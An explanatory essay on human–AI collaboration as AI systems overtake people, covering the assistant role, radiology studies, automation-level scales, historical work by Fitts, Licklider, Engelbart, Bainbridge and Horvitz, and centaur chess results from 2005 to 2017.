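# Human–AI collaboration when the AI is no longer the weaker partner

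## The assistant role and what it assumes

Human–AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a computer program or a legal brief. Most such arrangements put the AI in an assistant role, where it helps with a goal that a person sets and the person makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and found that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. This arrangement often rests on the assumption that the person is more capable than the AI, which was plainly true for decades but is now false for a growing number of tasks.

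Reading X-rays is a good example of this arrangement. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), seven radiologists read 336 images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. They first marked fractures without help. At least eight weeks later, they read the same images in a new order with a commercial AI tool that drew boxes around likely fractures, which they were free to ignore. Working alone, the average radiologist classified 83.4% of the examinations correctly, and the tool classified 74.8% correctly. Radiologists using the tool reached 90.7%.

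The radiologist is the tool's principal, the party it works for and whose goals count. She in turn works for the patient, and such chains are common. She also holds the initiative, meaning that she chooses and starts the next step, while the tool only processes the images it receives. The tool is therefore near the bottom of any scale of autonomy levels, which rank AI systems by how much they do without a person's involvement.

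Authority is harder to place because it comes in two kinds. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its model, a principal has probability *E* of learning enough to judge the available projects, and her subordinate has probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, since her own guess would probably be worse. He therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although she could overrule him every time. Overload and urgency lower *E*, which shifts real authority to the subordinate without any change in the rules. Approving proposals she has not read is sensible for her as long as their aims do not differ too much.

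The fracture study shows some of this. When the radiologists changed their reading of an image between rounds, 74.6% of the changes went towards the tool's answer, and 82.8% of those were correct. But they beat the tool by 16 points, so they cannot have simply accepted its answers.

Relative ability means how well the AI alone does a task compared with the person alone. Here the AI was the weaker partner and still helped. The result counts as augmentation because the person did better with the AI than alone. It also counts as synergy, which many papers call complementarity, because the pair did better than either alone. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from an average of 9.9 to 4.7 over the 107 examinations, even though the tool by itself produced 18 false alarms. The study is small, and since everyone read unaided first, practice may account for part of the improvement.

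An AI can keep the assistant role even when it is more accurate than the people it assists. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, tested three radiologists on abdominal X-rays of 158 small children, some of whom had an intussusception, a dangerous folding of one stretch of bowel into the next. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the radiologists scored 0.640 alone, the AI 0.862, and the radiologists with the AI's output 0.792. This is augmentation without synergy, because the radiologists scored higher with the AI than without it, but lower than the AI alone. With so few readers and patients, the gap between the AI's score and the assisted radiologists' score could be chance. It is harder to dismiss the fact that the AI caught 81.7% of the sick children, while the radiologists with its output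 caught 47.6%, slightly fewer than without it.

### What "less capable" can mean

Such scores measure only skill at doing the task, so they don't rank overall intelligence. A partner can also be worse at judging a finished result, or know less about what the person wants. An AI that does the task better than a person can still be much worse at understanding what that person asked for.

People have no guaranteed lead over AI in judging work, though they often seem more secure there than in producing it, since a person can recognise a good translation without being able to write one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) places much of the remaining human role in checking AI output. It separates this skill from preference-setting, the choice of goals, because lack of practice can erode the ability to check but does not obviously erode the ability to choose goals.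 Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report of November 2026, describes a preprint in which 15 language models checked medical papers containing deliberately planted errors of method. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors. Human reviewers had found 27% in a test from 2008.

The comparison makes the models look better than they are. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection. The models also benefited from later reporting standards. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, it would be rash to assume that a person who cannot match an AI's work can grade it.

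The person starts out knowing more about what they want than the AI does, even if the AI is better at the task. A radiologist may read a scan less accurately than the software and still know that the patient's family dreads another operation. *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI* (Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas, 2025) documents the gap between what people want and what the AI produces in ordinary use. Students on a network science course had to use a language model to generate data with particular properties, and the researchers coded their prompts. Instructions (249) and specifications (239) were the most common. Students expressed disagreement with the output 57 times and agreement 15 times, often in long threads where the output repeatedly failed to match the request.

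Some misses in that study may have come from bad execution rather than a failure to understand the request. One student, for example, complained that a list contained only 100 connections when the task needed more. The two kinds of failure look alike from the outside but need different remedies. A more capable model helps with execution, but a missing fact about the person has to come from that person or from evidence about them.

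### Directing someone who knows more

People have long given orders to others more capable than they are, and the law of legal representation sets out how clients do this with lawyers. Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's model rules, reproduced in its *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and to consult the client about the means. Even a client who knows no law decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to waive a jury and whether to testify.

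The official comment in the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* describes how lawyers and clients divide the remaining decisions. Clients "normally defer to the special knowledge and skill of their lawyer" on technical and tactical matters. Lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on concern for third persons the case might hurt. Each side yields where the other knows more or has more at stake, but the client remains the principal. A client may authorise specific actions in advance, and may revoke that permission or dismiss the lawyer at any time.

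Both moves have counterparts in work with AI. Deference means that the AI leaves a decision to the person even though it could act itself. Delegation means that the person hands over a whole task or subtask, including the choices made within it. The parallel has limits, because a lawyer has a licence that can be revoked, belongs to a profession with a long record, and may withdraw from a case over a fundamental disagreement. But it does show that the principal need not be the more able party.

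Some features of common AI designs require the person to be more able than the AI, and others do not. The clearest example of the first kind is giving the person the final say on every answer. When the person and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. A person who overrules the AI at every disagreement gets the same score she would have gotten alone. To score higher than the AI, she must overrule it selectively and be right more often than wrong when she does. This is easy if she is the stronger partner, but if she is the weaker one, she has to know which of her doubts about the AI's answers to trust.

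Step-by-step approval also depends on the person's skill, but at judging the work rather than doing it. A person who cannot tell a good step from a bad one adds only delay. Approval can also serve as consent, as when software stops before it spends money or deletes files. To give consent, the person needs to understand the stakes but doesn't need to be the better engineer. Correction by example depends most directly on skill at doing the work. The person provides the answers and the developer trains the system to reproduce them, so a system that copies faithfully also copies the person's mistakes.

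People don't need to be more capable than an AI to set its goals or to have the right to stop it. AI developers defend these features of the role on other grounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* has models follow a chain of command, from the company's own rules through developers to users, and the company says it does this because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses the word "principals" for Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. It defends oversight, which means checking an AI's work or conduct with the power to correct or stop it, because imperfect training might leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. The same document anticipates AI whose capabilities "may come to rival or exceed our own", so its argument for oversight does not require people to be more capable.

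These are companies' statements of intent, and Anthropic concedes that its models may not always live up to them. The argument also has a gap, because people can keep the right to stop an AI no matter how much more capable it is, but they need good judgment to know when to use that right. Not everyone agrees that people should run the work, either. *Human Tool* (2026) proposes that the AI manage the workflow and call on people as it would call on software tools.

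### AI against people in late 2026

AI now outperforms people on many bounded tasks with a checkable answer. Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (October 2026), a Hungarian news report, covered a study in *Science* of a Microsoft system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. On 304 difficult published cases, the system was right 83% of the time. General practitioners and other non-specialist physicians, who could consult textbooks and online sources, were right 36% of the time. In practice such cases usually go to specialists or teams, which the study did not test. GPT-5, by then an older model, reached 78.9% without Microsoft's additions.

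In other areas, people remain far ahead. In a July 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues cite a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks. They list other human strengths, including reliability over long projects and awareness of one's own errors, but much of their evidence for those strengths dates from 2023 to 2025. They also note that several gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing.

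Even within one hospital department, whether AI outperforms doctors can depend on which doctors it is compared with. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes a comparison on chest X-rays in which AI detected 64.4% of the abnormalities, emergency physicians detected 49.2%, and an expert radiologist detected 83.9%.

An agent's skill when working alone is also a poor guide to how well it works with others. A strong agent may lack skill-compatibility, the ability to act so that a weaker partner can carry on from where it stops. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026), a November press release, reports a related weakness in a cooperative video game in which a virtual rope ties the players together. All-human teams won 84% of their games, while teams of AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1,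 won 14%. People who played beside an AI fell more often than people in all-human teams. Skillprint sells evaluations of this kind of skill and ran only 25 all-human games, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Measuring the person, the AI and the pair

To find out what a collaboration achieves, an experimenter needs to score the person alone, the AI alone, and both together on comparable cases. Suppose an auditor sorts 100 invoices into genuine and fraudulent.

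| Who decides | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 80 |
| AI alone | 90 |
| Auditor who sees the AI's verdict | 86 |

Augmentation is the pair's score minus the auditor's score alone, 86 − 80, a gain of 6. Synergy compares the pair with the better of the two working alone, here the AI, so the result is 86 − 90, a loss of 4. This could happen if the auditor overruled the AI eight times, twice rightly and six times wrongly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) states the test in terms of expected loss, *L*, where lower is better. The pair achieves complementarity only if *L*(pair) < min{*L*(AI), *L*(human)}. If each wrong answer adds one point of loss, the pair's loss is 14 and the AI's is 10, so the pair fails the test.

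If the firm had never run the AI alone, it would have seen only the gain of 6 and called the project a success. Studies often omit this test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone. On average, the human–AI pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone, as in the 2024 analysis.

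The score for the person alone needs as much care, since it depends on who the person is and what resources they may use. Margondai and colleagues discuss an earlier preprint on 304 cases from the same medical journal, in which physicians who couldn't use search engines or consult colleagues averaged 20%. Physicians with reference works later reached 36%. When the human baseline is low, the AI looks stronger and augmentation looks easier to achieve.

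Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, the useful question is whether the AI improves the person's work, rather than whether the pair achieves synergy. Synergy also can't be measured on tasks that neither partner can do alone, because there is no individual score to compare with the team's.

Even with all three scores, the conclusion applies only to the AI that was tested. In the model from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a pair can outperform both of its members only while the AI is strong enough to help but not strong enough to replace the person. This range of ability narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's, because the person in the model treats the AI's answer as independent confirmation even though it partly repeats what she already knew.

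## 1951 to 2000: dividing work between people and machines

Research on how to share work between people and machines began with air traffic control. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951) compared people and machines function by function for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Paul Fitts, a psychologist, wrote the report with nine colleagues. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the 11 statements of the comparison, given here in slightly shorter form.

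| People appeared better at | The machines of 1951 appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
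| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates everything in the right-hand column and leaves the rest to a person.

Such a list goes out of date as machines improve. Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951 that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They noted that nobody had yet built a machine that could reason inductively, which machine learning systems now do. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou pointed out that computers could beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces.

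The rule behind the list, which gives each function to whoever performs it better, has not become outdated in the same way. But under this rule, machines take over more work each time they improve, and there is no reason to keep a person on a task that a machine does better. In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts on the list but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that if a person's work is comparable to a machine's, a machine can replace the person. Fitts came to a similar view and called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". In 1962 he wrote that anyone who understood how a person performs a function could presumably program a computer to perform it at least as well. On that view, the left-hand column lists only what psychologists have yet to explain.

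Dekker and Woods argued in 2002 that people and computers have no fixed strengths to list. Automating one function changes the work that remains, often in ways the designers did not expect, so they wanted designers to ask how people and computers will coordinate rather than who does what. De Winter and Dodou replied that designers cannot use this advice to decide whether to automate a particular function. Designers can decide that with the list, which also matches engineers' usual practice of automating routine work first. That is a fair defence of the list as a description of practice. De Winter and Dodou also argued that people in highly automated systems still supplied the pattern recognition, induction and improvisation. That claim is harder to defend now that an AI system has beaten general practitioners at diagnosing difficult published cases.

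### Licklider's interim and Engelbart's clerk

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of his working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reports that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He had studied only himself and hoped he was not typical, but the record suggested a division of labour in which the computer does the preparation and leaves the thinking to the person.

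People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable events that no program covered. The computer would have a nearly complete version of the assistant role, testing the hypotheses against data, running simulations, calculating and plotting. It would also attempt some diagnosis and pattern matching, but with "a clearly secondary status".

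Licklider did not expect the arrangement to be permanent. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions people then considered their own. Before that, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider therefore allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

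Licklider had already seen some large automated systems in which the machine did most of the work. The remaining operators were "there more to help than to be helped", and mainly did what nobody had found a way to automate. He did not count these systems as partnerships.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) set out to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He did not intend this as an interim arrangement. The system he wanted to improve was a trained person together with tools, language and methods of work. Computers would be among the tools, language included the concepts the person thinks with, and training made the rest usable.

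Engelbart gives the example of an architect working at a large screen with a computer he calls a "clerk". The architect enters floors and walls, shifts the whole building about five feet and checks whether glare from the windows could blind drivers on the road above. The clerk computes that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but it never proposes a building of its own.

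Licklider's partnership relied on people and computers having different abilities, so a change in their relative abilities could end it. Engelbart's programme focused on increasing the person's abilities. He thought a person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", and expected gains to continue until every contributing discipline had come to a standstill. For him, success meant that a person did better with the computer than without it (augmentation). He did not need to ask whether the pair also did better than the computer alone (synergy), because the computer "clerk" in his architect example could not design anything by itself. His framework therefore offers little guidance when the computer is a better designer than the architect.

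### Ten levels and four functions

Fitts's list assigns each function wholly to one side, but in many real systems, people and machines share the work within a function. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles, which could use some computer control but could not yet do unfamiliar jobs alone. They described a scale of ten degrees of automation, which is best known in the later version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in their paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

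| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
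| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

A distracted operator holds up the work at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. From level 7 onwards, she can only react to what the computer has already done, and from level 8 she may not hear about it at all. The scale ranks authority and information rather than ability, so it does not distinguish a level 4 computer that gives excellent advice from one that gives terrible advice. Researchers still adapt scales of this kind to AI agents.

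A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer does. Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A tool that marks likely fractures on an X-ray is highly automated in the second function but barely in the third, since the radiologist still decides what the image shows. Emergency braking in a car automates all four. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can leave them with new coordination to do.

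Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, compared levels of automation in a simulated control task. They hoped that intermediate levels would keep operators involved and aware of what the system was doing, and so reduce the trouble people have when they must take back control of a process they have only been watching.

### Bainbridge on the operator's remaining job

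In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained why that trouble arises. Computers were taking over the running of plants, and designers tended to regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automated as much as they could. The operator kept the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and also had to watch the system and take over when it failed.

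Taking over from the computer requires manual skill and an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators get both from running the plant, which the computer now does for them. The failures that reach them are likely to be unusual, so they need more skill than before despite having had less practice. Bainbridge therefore concluded that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial. The most reliable systems may even need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. She also observed that the early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, experience that the next generation of operators would not have.

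Watching the system is hard because people cannot keep paying close attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also argued that if a designer gives a decision to a computer because human judgment is not good enough for it, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting the computer's answer. She considered judging those answers an impossible task for the operator.

The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". De Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report had already urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. It had also warned that a pilot who always used automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand. Bainbridge explained how successful automation makes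 the problem worse. Her paper is mainly an argument, so it does not establish how quickly skills fade or how often a takeover fails.

### Shneiderman and Maes: direct control or delegation

Personal computers raised a milder version of the same question: how much should a program do on its own initiative? Shneiderman and Maes debated this at two conferences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, favoured direct manipulation, in which users point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can undo their actions.

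One of Shneiderman's examples plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. Some odd yellow lines looked like a software bug. When the researchers clicked on them, they found groups of young people arrested on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person's eye picks up. He cared most about responsibility, and believed people take responsibility for their actions when they feel in control and can predict what the system will do.

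Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted software agents that learn a user's interests and act on them unprompted. In Kasbah, an online marketplace her group built, a user could tell an agent to sell a music CD for $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out until near the end of a two-month period. The user set the goal and the limits, and delegated the haggling to the agent.

Maes argued for agents on the grounds that the web was too large and disorderly to show on one screen, many new users had little training, and people with too much to do delegate even tasks they could do themselves. These reasons did not depend on agents being better than people. But she also compared agents to car mechanics. She did not want to fix her own engine and did not mind never learning how, as long as she could always call someone who knew. In that comparison the person who delegates is the less able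 party, much like a client with a lawyer. Maes accepted that users would give up control over details, but insisted that they be able to take it back.

The two disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes said that an agent still needs a good direct-manipulation interface beside it. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive programs could be useful in the background if the part users saw stayed predictable. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organised data, while hers were often untrained people on the web.

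An audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, where mistakes are dangerous. Maes replied that she worked on problems where an error does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman said that people in an emergency can only do what they have rehearsed, which is close to Bainbridge's point. Neither argued for handing a dangerous decision to an agent.

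Even cheap automation can require some knowledge to use. During one of the debates, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera without knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Almost all the pictures came out blurred.

### Horvitz's threshold for acting

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed a way to decide when a program should act without waiting for an instruction. Mixed initiative means that either the person or the program may start the next step. Horvitz's program at Microsoft, LookOut, read the e-mail a user had open and could offer to put a meeting in the calendar. It used the words of the message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It kept learning by recording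 which messages led the user to open the calendar.

Whether the program should act depends on *p* and on the value to the user of four possible outcomes. Suppose the values are these:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1 | 0 |
| Program waits | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting is worth 0.4 when the user does want a meeting, because she can still enter it herself. The expected value of acting is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The expected value of waiting is 0.4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*. The two are equal when 1.6*p* = 1, so the threshold is *p* = 0.625. If *p* is 0.7, acting is worth 0.7 and waiting 0.58, so the program should act. If *p* is 0.5, acting is worth 0.5 and waiting 0.7, so it should wait.

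In general, the threshold is the loss from acting when the user doesn't want it, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting when she does. A user in a hurry loses more when the program waits, so if the 0.4 falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If she is concentrating on something else, the loss from an unwanted calendar window is greater, and the threshold rises.

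The program can also ask the user what she wants, which is less disruptive than an unwanted action but slower than doing what she wants right away. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 if she wants to schedule and 0.7 if she does not. With the original four values, the program should wait when *p* is below about 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above that. Horvitz also recommended doing less when the details were uncertain. When LookOut could not determine which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish.

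Relative ability affects this rule only through the four values. If the program schedules much better than the user, acting becomes more valuable compared with waiting, which lowers the threshold. But even if waiting were worth nothing to a user who needed the meeting, the threshold in this example would fall only to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, so a program that is excellent at making appointments would still need evidence that the user wants one.

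### What the designs took for granted about the person

Licklider's scientist had to be skilled enough to judge the computer's results, as did an operator at level 5 to judge its suggestions before approving them. At level 6, the operator had to do so within a time limit. Neither scheme included a way to check whether the person was able to judge them. Engelbart made training part of the system, and Bainbridge saw that skill needs continuing practice, but both still relied on the person for the understanding that the machine lacked.

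Maes and Horvitz asked less of their users, who mainly had to know what they wanted and notice whether they had got it. This was easy in their examples. A user could spot a wrong calendar entry at a glance and correct it in seconds. The CD seller could check that the agent had kept to her $9 minimum without knowing how to bargain. But if it sold the CD for $9, she could not tell from the sale whether a better negotiator would have got $11.

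## 1997 to 2026: chess teams after engines overtook people

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½. Over the next two decades, players teamed up with chess programs, or engines, that came to play far better than any person. Tournament tables recorded the teams' results.

Kasparov thought people and engines would make good partners because each was strong where the other was weak. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the first trial of the idea, a 1998 match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player could test any move on a computer but decided for himself what to play. Kasparov called this format Advanced Chess, and it kept the engine as an assistant.

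A month before the León match, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but at León, where both used engines, they drew 3–3. Kasparov attributed the closer result to the engines catching both players' tactical mistakes, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six fast games are weak evidence, but it makes sense that giving everyone the same assistance with a skill narrows the gap between people who differ in that skill. No engine played alone at León, so the match could not show whether either player with an engine was better than the engine alone.

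### Two amateurs and three computers

Freestyle chess dropped most of the restrictions. A team could use any number of people and computers, and an engine could also enter alone. Players call a team of people and engines a centaur. In 2005, the German software company ChessBase hosted a freestyle tournament on its server with a first prize of $10,000.

Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer, did not reach the quarter-finals. A grandmaster with a weaker machine outplayed the only unaided engine that did. In one game, the engine let its pawns get stuck on squares where they blocked its own bishop, and the commentator thought only a person could have planned to exploit this so many moves ahead.

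The winning team, ZackS, consisted of Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that some grandmasters in the field were rated 1,000 points above them. Under the Elo rating system, a player can expect to score about 3 points in 1,000 games against an opponent rated that far above them.

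Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or the engines' suggestions. Each partner explored different lines, and then they compared the engines' evaluations of the best ones. They had also studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position.

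In the decisive game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of engine games. He had found a key pawn advance in a correspondence game several months earlier. Later, almost every engine recommended the same quiet pawn move, but the pair played a queen move because it made advancing the central pawns awkward for their opponent. They won the game and took the match 2½–1½.

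Kasparov concluded from the tournament that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to a strong human with a machine and an "inferior process". By process he meant the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into a position. Retellings often omit this condition. In 2018, for example, the writer James Bridle claimed that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer.

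The tournament is only weak evidence for the lesson. ZackS finished a point ahead of everyone else in both the qualifier and the main event, so a lucky final cannot explain the result. But the team also had two people, three computers and extensive opening study, and nobody tested which of these made the difference. Two years later, a ZackS entry came 54th out of 112 in the sixth tournament of the series.

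### Engines pull ahead

The last major match between a world champion and an engine was in 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz without winning a game. In 2009, an engine running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, playing at a level equivalent to a rating of 2898. A year earlier, a rating of 2705 had been enough for 28th place in the world. By 2020, a match between a person and an engine needed a large handicap to be interesting. The Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 in games that Komodo started without one of its knights. Most commentators had expected Komodo to win despite the handicap.

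Unaided engines also began to do well in freestyle. In the second tournament, in 2006, players had only 45 minutes each plus five seconds a move, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team using Hydra came first, the programmer Vasik Rajlich with his engine Rybka came second, and Rybka by itself came third. The organisers planned to return to a slower pace so that people could contribute more. Nickel's *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that most of the titled players in the fourth tournament, held that autumn, lost out to computer specialists with powerful machines.

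In June 2007, Rybka, running unaided on 32 processors, won the main stage of the sixth tournament with five wins and three draws. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the entrants let their engines play automatically, and that five of the ten who qualified for the final were unaided engines. On those figures, having a person on the team made no visible difference.

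In the final three weeks later, however, centaurs took the first four places. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel credits their opening preparation. He had faced the 32-processor machine in the main stage without knowing whether a person was helping it. Before the final, everyone knew what it was and could prepare for it.

The organisers barred automatic play from the seventh tournament on, after it had caused technical trouble. ChessBase explained the ban in a guide for players, where it also described person and machine together as "considerably stronger than pure engines". The series could no longer test that claim once every team had to enter its moves by hand.

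### Did a person plus an engine beat an engine?

The best direct comparison comes from a 2014 tournament in which 30 invited players could choose each round whether to play as centaurs or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the games between centaurs and unaided engines from the first 18 of the 29 rounds.

| | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins | Centaurs' score |
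|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur has White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Centaur has Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| All games | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56% corresponds to a lead of about 40 rating points. The centaurs had White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. Giving both colours equal weight cuts the lead to about 30 points. Even the uncorrected lead could be luck, since two equally strong sides would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time.

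Hardware also mattered. In 30 of these games, the opponent was a private engine on unusually powerful machines, and each side won four, with 22 draws. The centaurs' whole lead came from the other 66 games. The "unaided" engines also had some human help, because they used opening books that people had prepared. Nickel was the tournament director and had long promoted freestyle, though his opinion of it does not affect the game scores.

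*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* tested the claim by judging moves instead of results. It used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

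This mixed result is hard to interpret. The engines with the smallest errors had two hours for their first 40 moves, far more time than most freestyle players had. The grading engine also spent less time on each move than the players did, so it could have marked some good moves as mistakes.

In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine called Zor came first and the best human–engine team came third. Kasparov said that year he was confident that a team with the right operator could still outperform the best machines. He may have been right about some operators, but the evidence that a person improved on an engine comes from 2005 to 2014. That evidence was strongest for slow games with time to prepare, and by the end of that period the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Making the same claim about the engines of 2026 would require newer results.

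### What the person added, and for how long

Choosing between engines helped as long as they had different weaknesses, as it did for ZackS in 2005. It would not have helped if one engine had been better in every position. According to Nickel, it mattered less between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka dominated its rivals, and mattered again when several engines were close in strength. In one 2014 game, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines rated it no better than a draw, so he settled for an equal endgame. While he was thinking, his opponent saw Komodo find the check. In later tests on an ordinary computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find it, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show it at all. Checking with another engine could have won Günes the game.

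The human advantage in steering the opening lasted longer. It gave ZackS their decisive win in 2005 and helped the centaurs in the 2007 final. In 2014, the centaurs scored 20 of their 24 wins over engines with White, and Nickel concluded that their edge almost vanished if they gained nothing from the opening. People did much of this work before the game, when they could spend weeks looking for positions that a particular engine misjudged.

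A person can manage an engine's computing time by telling it to search longer in a critical position, or to compare several moves instead of following one. But operating the engine has always used up the team's clock, while an unaided engine also calculates during its opponent's turn. By 2014, ordinary four-core computers correctly played many endgames that slower machines had misplayed, so a person had little left to manage in those positions.

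Correspondence chess removes the time pressure by giving players days to consider a move. The sport's international federation does not forbid engines, although even finalists in its championships see grey areas in their use. Skill at ordinary chess seems to matter much less in correspondence play. Nickel's rating in ordinary chess never exceeded 2128, well below grandmaster level, yet in January 2020 he was ninth in the world at correspondence chess with 2626. The two ratings come from separate lists and are not directly comparable. In 2005, he beat Hydra in a correspondence match with two wins and a draw.

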